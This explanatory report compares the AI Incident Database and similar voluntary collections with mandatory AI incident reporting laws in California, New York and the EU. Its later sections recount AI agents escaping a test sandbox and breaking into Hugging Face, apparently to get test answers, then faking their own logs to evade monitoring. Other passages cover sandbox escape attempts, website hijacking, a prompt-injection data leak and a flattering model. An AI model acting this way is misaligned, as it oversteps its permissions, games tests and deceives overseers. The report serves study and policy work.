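# The AI Incident Database and other voluntary records of AI harm, compared with mandatory reporting

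## How the AI Incident Database and similar collections work

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a free public collection of events in which, according to press stories, court filings or other published documents, an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, opened it to the public in November 2020 with the Partnership on AI, a body that technology companies fund and that companies and civil society groups govern together. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs the database. Two other collections cover much of the same ground: the AIAAIC repository, which Charlie Pownall founded in 2019, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. All three are voluntary records built mainly from published material, whereas under mandatory reporting a law obliges a company to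 tell an authority what went wrong.

### The aviation model

The idea for the AI Incident Database came from aviation, where deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that airlines owe much of their safety to a shared archive of past failures. AI had no such archive, so companies kept making the same mistakes. Aviation also records events that stop short of disaster. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", but if it burns someone, it is an "accident".

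McGregor hoped that people building AI products would search the archive before launch. A manager planning a recommender system for children would find Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos, and write requirements to prevent a repeat. A risk officer at a social network would find the machine translation that turned "good morning" into "attack them" and led to the user's arrest.

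His second model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, a public list of computer security flaws that gives each flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. The AIID numbers its incidents for the same reason. In 2020, it listed 18 documents about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes under a single number, Incident 3.

US law requires the aviation industry to report incidents and accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration, and expert investigators then add their findings to the file. No such duty covered AI in 2020, so the AIID collected events notorious enough to reach the popular or research press. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore describes the contents as "public incidents". McGregor modelled the AIID on aviation's archive, but without the compulsory reports or investigators, and he credited aviation's archive with only part of the fall in deaths.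 The 81-fold figure reflects the archive, reporting and investigations together with decades of better training and safety systems, so it doesn't measure the effect of an archive alone.

McGregor began work on the database in late 2018. Several people, including Pownall, already kept private lists of AI failures and handed them over, according to the Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*. A research assistant, Sam Yoon, started from links that the researchers Roman Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson had gathered, searched Google for key words those links suggested, and read the promising results on the first three pages. Yoon left out hypothetical, academic or harmless cases. The database opened with more than 1,000 documents, which made up 77 incidents in its early months. By July 2022 a new non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, was behind the database, as Schwartz (2022) announced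 in *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting*.

### What counts as an incident

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives a short definition of an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." The current rulebook for editors, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), adds that the harm may be to people, property or the environment, and explains what each word in the definition covers.

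The word "alleged" allows editors to include unproven claims. A pending lawsuit or a newspaper report can be enough, provided at least one source supports the essential event. Editors do not decide who is right. They mark doubt with words such as "reportedly", and state an event as fact when a company has admitted it or a court has found that it happened. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify or remove the record.

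"Near harm" covers a chain of events that could easily have caused harm if something outside the system had not intervened. For example, a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, or a bank employee stops a transfer by a customer who was fooled by a cloned voice. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. This definition is narrower than the usual idea of a near miss. The 2025 article *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, for instance, counts any event that could have caused harm but did not.

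"Implicated" is the broadest of the three. Editors consider an AI system implicated if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not have malfunctioned or been the only cause. Incident 1697, among the newest on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page in September 2026, concerns a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly misused a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. A company's leak of data gathered for training AI, however, does not count as an AI incident if it resulted from a failure of ordinary access controls.

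To meet the definition, an event must also have occurred. A paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable to attack doesn't qualify, because it describes a danger and nothing has happened to anyone yet. Submissions of this kind accumulated in the review queue for two years, and in December 2022 McGregor and two colleagues defined a separate category for them, the "issue".

### From a published story to an incident record

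Anyone may submit a document, and the AI Incident Database's *About* page encourages people to do so even when they doubt that the event qualifies. But in July 2026 the leaderboard credited Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, with 902 new incidents, more than half of all the incidents then in the database. Anonymous submitters were credited with 156, and Khoa Lam, a former data editor, with 93.

Atherton and McGregor illustrate the steps with an emergency bankruptcy motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*. The motion contained legal errors generated by AI.

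The submitter enters a source document, which the AIID calls a "report", with its web address, title, author, dates and full text. Court filings and regulators' notices are the preferred starting point, followed by independent journalism. An editor checks for a specific event, a causal role for AI and a real harm. A case involving AI errors in a legal motion passes this check once a lawyer files the motion, because the errors then burden a court and the other parties. It would normally fail if the firm caught the errors in a private draft.

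Next the editor searches the existing records for the same event by company, system, place and case name. If a record exists, the editor adds the new document to it, whether the document is another newspaper's story or covers a later lawsuit, fine or apology over the same event. The editor may record a new event as a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system and has similar causes and harm. Any other qualifying event gets a new incident number.

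The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and dates the record by the event, which for a defective motion means the day it was filed. The title for Sullivan & Cromwell presents the errors as fact, while the title for Incident 1695, about an AI scribe that put a false claim of drug use into an Australian patient's medical notes, includes the word "Reportedly". McGregor left titles out of the original design in 2020 because corporate and non-profit partners would have struggled to agree on them, and because accounts of an event change as people learn more. Today's records rely much more on the editors' summary.

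Three fields name the alleged developer of the system, the alleged deployer, and those harmed or nearly harmed. Each name goes with a general class, so researchers can compare cases.

- Sullivan & Cromwell is the deployer, under "law firms".
- The parties to the bankruptcy case are among the harmed, under "parties to legal proceedings". Editors can add the court if the evidence supports it.
- The developer has to come from a source. If a firm has not disclosed which tool it used, editors may not guess, even from the firm's list of clients.

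A fourth field holds the product or type of system.

Classification is the last step, and outside groups do much of it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built one scheme for describing the harms, technology and circumstances. Under the procedure in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, two people classify each incident independently, a peer reviews their work, and CSET spot-checks a random selection before publication. A newer tool at MIT classifies incidents with a language model, which reads the raw source documents and rates the severity of harm in ten categories.

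### The AIAAIC repository and the OECD monitor

According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page, Pownall's collection started in June 2019 as a private professional project on the reputational risks of AI and only later became a public-interest resource. Its scope still reflects that origin. AIAAIC describes its subject as "incidents and controversies" relating to AI, algorithms and automation, so a case can qualify because people are arguing about it, and the technology need not strictly be AI.

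For *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) submitted an incident to both AIAAIC and the AIID and found the procedures similar. Both accept voluntary submissions from anyone, and reviewers check entries before publication. The databases differ more in what they contain. AIAAIC's definition of an incident is based on a sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and it has no explicit test of whether AI caused harm. Its 2024 entries included Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images, and scientific journals publishing papers with introductions written by AI. Agarwal and Nene judged that the journals case would not meet the OECD's definition.

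Software, rather than a human editor, picks the entries in the OECD monitor. The monitor entered its first phase in 2023, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the method it has used since November 2024. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The monitor takes the events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles, and if these labels disagree with the event's label, the monitor uses the majority label. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles. The OECD does not verify what the articles report.

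The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human or labour rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. This category is much wider than the AIID's "near harm" because it doesn't require a chain of events towards a particular victim to have begun. In October 2026 the monitor listed North Korea's test of an AI-guided torpedo and a change in Meta's terms of business as hazards. The change would let Meta scrape companies' websites for training data. Under the AIID's rules, cases like these would be "issues" at most.

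The monitor also uses software to find duplicates. It compares the summary of each new event with the ten most similar summaries already on file and uses a language model to decide whether any of them belong together. Articles are added to an event for only four days after it happens, and the OECD warns that later coverage will probably appear as a separate event. If a robotaxi blocked an ambulance and a regulator opened an investigation two months later, an AIID editor would attach the regulator's notice to the existing record, while the OECD's software might well count a second incident. The software can also misgroup same-day coverage. On 16 October 2026, a plan by the G7 countries to rehearse for AI-driven cyberattacks appeared in two entries, one of its own and one shared with an unrelated admission by the Chinese company Tencent.

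### How large the collections are

Agarwal and Nene counted 657 incidents in the AIID on 5 May 2024. According to CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, the total passed 1,200 during 2025, with 279 added in the year to that point. On 27 July 2026 it was 1,597. The highest incident number is higher than the total because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicate records.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 18,400 entries in mid-October 2026, more than eleven times as many as the AIID. This ratio does not measure the difference in harm found, because the OECD's total includes hazards, which made up five of the sixteen newest entries at that time, and an unknown number of repeats. The AIID's methods also lower its own count, since one record can include years of follow-up coverage and a repeated failure can be added to an older case as a variant.

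Even within the AIAAIC repository, the total depends on what is counted. Agarwal and Nene found 905 incidents there in May 2024. Two months later, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) reported more than 1,500 "incidents and issues" in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, the latest figure available. Most of the difference probably comes from including "issues", since the repository is unlikely to have grown that much in two months. The entries drew on an estimated 10,000 or more media, research, legal and other reports, or about seven per entry, so AIAAIC also groups several accounts of a case under one entry.

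The three totals can't be added together either, because the same event can appear in all of them. By May 2024, AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents in the AIID.

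## How a public record differs from a legal duty to report

"Reporting" an AI incident can mean three things. Outsiders can catalogue events that are already public, as the AI Incident Database's editors do. A company can choose to disclose a failure. Or a law can require the company to notify an authority or the people affected.

### Cataloguing and voluntary disclosure

Cataloguers need no company's permission, but they depend on what other people have published. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, explain that these accounts leave out information needed to explain why an incident happened. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser. Suppose one opens a page containing hidden instructions and sends its user's private data to a stranger. A newspaper can establish that the data leaked, but to find out why,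 an investigator would want the agent's activity log, the reasoning it wrote down as it worked, and the developer's records of how the system screens web pages. Voluntary databases usually lack this material because it is sensitive and the companies hold it.

Voluntary disclosure can bring some of this evidence out. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the model became excessively flattering. Users could see the flattery for themselves, but not its cause. Ezell and colleagues recount OpenAI's explanation that several changes to the model's training had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. However, the company decides which failures to disclose, when, and in how much detail, so a reader of OpenAI's account can't tell how many other updates went wrong without an announcement. Securities law limits this freedom a little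 by obliging listed US companies to tell investors about material facts.

### The model of data breach notification

The best-known legal duty to disclose a computer-related failure covers stolen personal data. California passed the first such law in the United States in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. A business that owns computerised personal information about Californians must notify them if an unauthorised person has acquired it, or if the business reasonably believes that one has. The original statute covered a person's name together with a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or a bank or card number with its access code. Legislators later added other data, including medical records. The duty generally doesn't apply to encrypted data.

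A company must notify people once their data is lost, even if no thief has yet used a card number. The duty falls on the business that owns the data. A contractor that only stores it must tell the owner immediately, and the owner then tells the public.

For more than twenty years, California's data breach law required businesses only to give notice "without unreasonable delay". Since January 2026, they have had 30 days to notify the people affected, with some extra time allowed for police investigations and for determining the extent of the breach. If a breach affects more than 500 Californians, the business must also send a sample of its notice to the state's attorney general, who publishes it. The law sets no standard fine for failing to give notice, but customers can sue for damages if a violation injures them.

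| | AIID record | Voluntary disclosure | California breach notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the account | Editors, from other people's documents | The company | The business that owns the data |
| Trigger | A published allegation of harm or near harm | The company's own choice | An unauthorised person acquires unencrypted personal information |
| Deadline | None | None | 30 days |
| Recipient | Anyone | Usually the public | The people affected, and the attorney general in larger cases |
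| Internal evidence | Only what others have published | Whatever the company decides to share | The company has it, but the notice need only give basic facts |
| Publicity | Public | Usually public | Individual notices; the attorney general publishes samples from larger cases |
| Sanction for silence | None | None | Lawsuits by injured customers |

The new AI laws follow this model by making the company responsible for reporting and giving it a deadline. But the company notifies a government office rather than the people affected, and the American laws require a report only after a far more serious event.

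### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

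- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model behaves.)
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

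A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

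Of the incidents on SB 53's list, only deception can be reportable before anyone suffers harm. The AIID includes AI errors in a bankruptcy motion and a police officer's misuse of licence-plate readers. SB 53 would not cover either incident, because the law firm and the officer are not frontier developers and neither incident resembles anything on the list.

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million each, but only for "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to.

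The public can't obtain these reports through records requests. The state may share them with legislators and the governor, though CalMatters (2025) noted that passages may be redacted where companies assert trade secrets. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

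New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the changes in that version brought some key definitions into line with California's. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a critical safety incident almost word for word as California does.

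The RAISE Act sets a much shorter deadline than SB 53. A developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) highlights both the shorter deadline and the "reasonable belief" standard. The standard probably matters as much as the number of hours, because a company can't put off the deadline by investigating until it is certain. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Its fines, which also apply only to large developers, can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Unlike SB 53, the Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

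Reports go to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. They are exempt from public access, although WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) says that DIGIT will summarise them in an annual public report. The statute sets the first annual report for 2028. DIGIT may also write rules to implement the Act, which may add reporting requirements, such as what happened after an incident.

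New York has already set up much of the system for administering the RAISE Act. DIGIT opened its registration portal for developers on 10 November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which Chip Dispatch says takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York acts as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws.

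### The EU's two duties

The EU's AI Act places reporting duties on two groups of companies. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses borrowers or marks exams. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any such model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

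Both duties apply to a "serious incident", which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This threshold is much lower than California's. One serious injury is enough, and a recruitment system that rejected applicants because of their ethnicity could meet the threshold without injuring anyone.

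Article 73 gives the provider legal duties that nobody has toward the AIID. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. It must do so as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report if it completes it later. It must also investigate the incident, and before informing the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

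Very little of this applies in practice yet. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed most obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts to August 2028. The delay includes the rules that define a high-risk system, so Article 73 probably covers almost no systems until then.

The reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. Providers must report "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Even a report filed on time may explain little. Ezell and colleagues observed that a 2025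 draft of the code called for a root-cause analysis, but the EU had not yet described how to conduct one or what information to use.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 10 or 2 in graver cases |
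| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | AI Office | National market surveillance authority |
| Public access to reports | Exempt from records requests | Exempt from records requests | Authorities must protect confidential information | Authorities must protect confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Member states decide |
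| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Mostly December 2027 |

### The Hugging Face breach

An event in the summer of 2026 shows how differently a public record and a legal duty to report can treat the same facts. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, AI agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, put the number of agents at 700.

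All the disclosures about the Hugging Face breach were voluntary. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to announce it, on 16 July, having detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. Nobody had yet publicly linked the breach to OpenAI, which said days later that its own models were responsible. In late August, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation to which OpenAI had agreed. It revealed far more than the first announcements, but OpenAI limited it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

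California received no mandatory report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". According to KQED, the law didn't apply because it covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

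The first reason rules out most of the definition, since no one has reported a death, an injury or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The deception clause is harder to rule out because it requires no injury. Its only exception is for evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. The METR and Redwood investigation, published after Snow spoke, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. The deception would still have to demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the Act sets no standard for judging this. The state's reading is therefore defensible, though the text doesn't require it.

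New York's law, which was not yet in force, would have left the same doubt. Its 72-hour deadline applies only to events that meet the definition it shares with California's law. The breach notification statute would not have applied to OpenAI either, because it places the duty on the business whose data was taken. Hugging Face would have had to notify Californians if the agents had acquired their unencrypted personal information. When KQED reported on the breach in July, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any customer data.

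*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, reports that OpenAI notified the European authorities of the incident. It most likely did so under the reporting duty for general-purpose models, which was already in force and whose code of practice expressly covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But the notification didn't give the public an account of the incident. GovAI adds that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

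The breach easily meets the AIID's definition of an incident. Hugging Face's announcement would have been enough for a record, because the company had already described the attacker as an automated agent. Editors would have had to omit the developer's name until OpenAI came forward. They could then have updated the record to list OpenAI as the alleged developer and deployer, and added its statement and later the August investigation. The record would include only what the investigators had published from the agents' logs.

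An entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) would depend on someone disclosing the incident. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Mission Local reported that California's SB 53 didn't cover the incident. For about four months, an AIID editor would have had no public source connecting the hijacking to AI.

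## What the databases' coverage shows about underreporting

The hijacking of the German website eventually became public, but some AI harm never reaches a public record. There is also a gap between the public record and what companies tell their investors. Researchers can measure this gap fairly well because the incident records and the companies' filings are both public. They can only infer how much AI harm the databases miss, because nobody has a complete count.

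### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a public database as a series of six filters:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and someone is able to notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
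4. Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Within scope: the report fits the database's definition.

A fatal robotaxi crash that a regulator investigates is likely to pass all six. They also imagine a harm that probably won't, in which a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. No applicant can afford to sue, and no journalist covers the story. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

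The losses compound from one filter to the next. Suppose 1,000 harmful events all fit the database's definition, so the sixth filter removes none of them. If each of the other five filters passes 90% of the events that reach it, about 590 events (1,000 × 0.9⁵) reach the database. If each passes 40%, about 10 do. Both percentages are hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real ones.

The same compounding losses also distort the mix of incidents. Suppose robotaxi crashes and unfair credit decisions were equally common. If 90% of the crashes but only 40% of the credit decisions passed each filter, the database would contain about 58 crashes for every credit decision. The AIID's largest categories may therefore be the harms that are easiest to notice and report.

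### How one editor's search changed the count

Which incidents a database records depends partly on where its editors look. AIID editors added 148 incident numbers from May to July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes reading local coverage after seeing reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election, then working backwards in time to find incidents that the foreign press had mostly ignored. The records go back to August 2025 and include fake airport videos of Kosovars arriving from abroad, some to support the politician Albin Kurti and others to oppose him.

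Local media had already reported these events, so the AIID's Kosovo count jumped because of Atherton's search rather than a sudden rise in harm. Atherton warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. A similar search would probably add records for many other countries whose press gets little attention abroad.

The number of incidents found also depends on the database. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AIID. The researchers removed duplicates, so these figures don't show each database's full coverage, but much of the sample evidently came from the OECD's automated search.

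### Why rising totals do not measure rising harm

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm gets reported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for one kind of harm: conversations in which a US user sought support about suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it.

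Researchers counted matching records in the AIID and the OECD monitor, then estimated the number of such conversations from OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT and from data on chatbot use.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| OECD monitor entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual OECD cases, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
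| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

On these estimates, the number of harmful responses rose because people used chatbots far more, even though each conversation became safer. The AIID's sixfold rise exaggerates the growth in harmful responses and doesn't reflect the improvement per conversation. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. The researchers' own model gave a 59% weight to use rising while harm per use fell, gave 10% to both rising, and left the rest unclassified.

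Dividing 12 records by 4 million conversations also doesn't give a reporting rate, because most of those conversations probably injured no one and a single record can cover any number of them. The researchers count between 10,000 and 110,000 harmful conversations in the AIID's 12 records for 2025, nearly all of them from two records. One of the two is based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

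Delays in adding incidents make it harder to compare years. In 2026, editors added Incident 1476, about a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021, so the AIID's total for 2021 was still growing five years later. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that adjusts AIID counts for this delay, the amount of AI use, and public attention measured by Google searches. Such adjustments can make years more comparable, but they can't recover events that nobody reported.

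### Estimating what two lists both missed

Epidemiologists often have to estimate the total number of cases of a disease from incomplete lists. If one list has n₁ cases, another has n₂, and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The second list provides a check on how complete the first is. If the two lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first (m / n₂) should roughly equal the share of all cases that appear on the first (n₁ / N). Solving for N gives the formula.

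In a hypothetical example, one database contains 600 incidents, another contains 300, and 60 appear in both. The first contains 60 of the second's 300 incidents, or 20%, so its 600 incidents should be about 20% of the total. That puts the total at about 3,000. Together the databases contain 840 different incidents, so about 2,160 are missing from both.

Real AI incident databases are far from independent. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, note that the AIID and AIAAIC both draw mainly on news and trade media. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD monitor probably share many sources too. Databases with shared sources are likely to record the same front-page stories and miss the same events that no newspaper covers. The overlap is then too large, so the estimated total is too low. If the imaginary databases shared 200 incidents because their editors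 read the same newspapers, the formula would give a total of only 900, with 200 missed by both.

Events that no journalist could have seen had no chance of entering either list, so even a perfect count of the overlap between them would leave those events out of the estimate.

Matching errors can push the estimate the other way. If a researcher misses that two records describe the same event, the overlap looks too small and the total too large. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AIID, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD monitor into 9,001 incidents since 2016. They told the language model that grouped the records to keep doubtful pairs apart, because losing an incident through a wrong merger is worse than leaving a duplicate. That rule makes sense for building a dataset, but it would inflate a two-list estimate.

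Nobody appears to have published a two-list estimate for AI incidents. A useful one would need a second list that doesn't come from the news, such as the notifications companies send to an authority.

### The incidents inside AI companies

A September 2026 report gave a rough idea of how much journalists don't see. Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had publicly disclosed six incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

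The Axios figure is a count of episodes in which an advanced model did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing a guardrail, trying to evade a monitor, escaping a sandbox (a closed test environment) or hijacking a website. It includes both failed and successful attempts, whether they happened in internal tests or in the outside world. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the model misbehave.

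Most of these incidents were "not known to have caused real-world harm", but Mills gives neither the exact number of incidents nor the share with no known harm. Investigators were still working, so some of the incidents may turn out to have harmed someone.

Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many cases. In one experiment, Anthropic gave its Opus 5.5 model a task it could complete only by escaping the sandbox, and the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts.

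Comparing these tens of thousands with the AIID's roughly 1,600 incidents doesn't show what share of harm goes unreported. An escape attempt that the sandbox stops would usually fall outside the AIID's definition, because a built-in safeguard prevented harm. Other episodes affected outsiders. In the days before the Axios report, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. Of the six filters, disclosure was the one that stopped many events the companies had already detected and recorded, and it is unknown how many of those events hurt anyone.

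### What companies tell their investors

Under US securities law, a listed company may have to disclose a fact if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, such as a lawsuit that might fail, materiality depends on both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be.

Because the materiality test concerns investors, a serious injury can be immaterial to a very large company. In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Allmendinger and colleagues found no mention of any AI harm in Amazon's last annual report before the accident or its first one after.

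Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked how often incidents in the AIID appear in companies' filings. They started with 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 and kept those they could confidently link to a US company that files regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This left 307 incidents at 21 companies, 238 of them at Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft. This method excluded private companies, including OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

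Chincholikar and Chawla then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident. They found:

- 4 incidents that the company specifically disclosed
- 3 for which it disclosed only a related legal matter, such as a lawsuit or investigation
- 278 for which it gave only generic warnings about a similar technology or harm
- 22 for which it disclosed nothing related

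Companies therefore disclosed at most 7 of the 307 incidents, or 2.3%. The legal category is unreliable, since a second reader classified all three of its cases differently. After a review, the researchers moved one case to the specific category, which left the total at 7. To check their search, they also read the full filings for 40 incidents they had classed as undisclosed and found no missed disclosures.

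The incidents that companies disclosed had mostly cost them money or involved courts and regulators. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring its robotaxi company, Cruise. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content appeared in the filings, nor did any of the 57 generative AI errors. This is roughly what one would expect if companies decide what to disclose based on materiality.

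A study published in November 2026 appears to show much more disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents with company filings from both before and after the event. They sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. In half of the cases, the company had disclosed the relevant type of risk before the incident, in its next regular filing, or both.

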